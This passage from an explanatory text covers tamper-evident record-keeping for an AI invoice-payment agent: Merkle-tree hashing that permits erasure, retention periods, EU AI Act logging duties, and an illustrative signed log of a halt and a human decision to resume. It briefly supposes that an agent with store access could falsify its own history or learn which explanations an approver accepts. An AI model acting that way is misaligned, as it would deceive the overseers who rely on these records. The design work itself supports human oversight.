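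Free text needs particular care because people copy records widely. Schrock points out that an agent's stated reason can leak details about customers, internal findings or fragments of its instructions, and prefers a rule identifier where one fits. The reason Alice gives can leak details too. "Order 7716 filed late" is more useful than a paragraph about the colleague who forgot it, and it keeps him out of the record.

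A supplier may be entitled to have its contact's personal data erased from the history. If the system uses one hash for the whole history, deleting a single email makes the rest impossible to verify. If it instead hashes each item with its own random value and joins the hashes in a Merkle tree, the company can delete the email and its random value but keep the hash. The investigator can still verify the other items and see that one is gone.

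The principals also have an interest in privacy. A record of how many minutes Alice spent on each card is also a record of her performance at work. The binding draft allows a record to contain only the hash of the approval, so the company keeps her name until someone with a good reason asks for it, but the approval does not count as evidence until the company produces it.

How long to keep each record depends on how long a dispute could still arise. Signed decisions are small, and old registry versions are needed to check them, so the company can keep both for as long as anyone might sue over a payment. It can delete the history of uneventful weeks much sooner, but should keep the history around each halt for as long as the signed decision about it. Once an investigation starts, the company must stop scheduled deletion of anything relevant. Today's signature schemes may become breakable within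 the lifetime of records that must last for decades. *Long-Term, Crypto-Agile Preservation of Authorization Evidence (EP-EVIDENCE-RECORD)* (Schrock, 2026), another draft, addresses this problem.

The agent should have no access to either store. With write access it could falsify its own history, and a faulty agent with read access might learn which explanations Alice tends to accept. Auditors need read-only access, and the system should log each time someone opens the archive.

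### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 is one of three articles in the EU's AI Act that bear on these records when an AI system is high-risk. It requires the system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial modifications, monitor the system after its sale, and let users monitor how it operates. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification, where the logs must include the identity of the people who verified a match.

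Article 19 requires the provider, the company that supplies the system, to keep the automatic logs it controls for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, may set a different period. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

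Article 26 also requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. The article does not specify what the deployer should record when it restarts the system. None of the three requires a signature or protection against tampering, so an ordinary log file containing `approved: true` might well comply.

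These duties are also postponed, to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Even if the invoice agent counted as high-risk, six months would be too short a time to keep its logs. The company could delete the log of 6 October 2026 on 6 April 2027. The supplier in this example complained a few weeks before that date, but if it had complained later, the log could already have been deleted.

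### The invoice agent's complete record

Alice cannot sign what has not happened yet, so no single signature can cover the whole case. The record has to be a series of entries in which each writer signs their own part. Here is the halt of 6 October, with hashes cut to four characters and all times in UTC:

```
ENTRY 411   Halt opened                       harness, 10:00:00
  Halt          2026-0117
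  Agent         invoice agent, live copy, launched by Carol
  Cause         drift 0.31, threshold 0.20
                3 payments matched no purchase order
  Software      model 5f0d, instructions 71be, tools c2a9
  Policy        halt policy, version 7
  Kept files    baseline 9c1f, history e07a, saved state b318

ENTRY 412   Decision requested                harness, 10:00:04
  Event         3f2b8c1e-7d40-4a95-9c6e-51d0a2e8b734
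  Asked         Alice; one signature required
  Card          8d42, drawn by card program 3.1
  Expires       14:00:00

ENTRY 413   Decision                            Alice, 10:38:09
  Covers        entries 411 and 412
  Decision      resume
  Scope         invoices under 500 euros, 8,000 euros in total,
                until 18:00 or the next halt
  Reason        orders 7716 to 7719 were filed late

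ENTRY 414   Decision accepted                verifier, 10:38:12
  Registry      version 41, Alice active
  Card opened   10:09:40
  Timestamp     10:38:11, outside authority, accurate to 1 s

ENTRY 415   Agent started                     harness, 10:38:20
  Loaded        saved state b318, with Alice's limits

ENTRY 416   Agent stopped                     harness, 18:00:00
  Cause         permission ended; no further halt
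  Payments      27, total 6,480 euros, largest 495 euros
  Drift         below 0.20 after 5 steps, 0.10 at the end

ENTRY 417   Held payments reviewed              Carol, 18:25:00
  Result        29 released, 1 cancelled as a duplicate

CHECKPOINT  417 entries, root 4e6b, to accountant, 23:00:00

ENTRY 418   Outcome checked           Bob, 7 October, 09:15:00
  Bank          27 agent payments and 29 released, all matching
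  Orders        7716 to 7719, dated 1 October,
                filed 6 October at 10:21
  Goods         received for 3 of the 4 orders
```

The investigator can verify Alice's signature on entry 413, hash the kept files, and ask the accountant for the checkpoint. The timestamp shows that Alice's signature existed by 10:38:12, so it could not have been made with a phone stolen later in the month. If the approval service recorded the time correctly, Alice had the card open for 28 minutes. The harness could have recorded false figures in entry 416 for what the agent paid, but Bob compared the entry's figures with the bank's.

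Alice's reason is the weak point. Somebody filed the four purchase orders 21 minutes after the halt, and that person could have forgotten to file them earlier or could have been dishonestly covering for payments already made. We can't tell which from Alice's signature. The deliveries support the innocent explanation for three of the orders. The fourth is still open, and Bob should add another entry when the goods arrive or fail to arrive.
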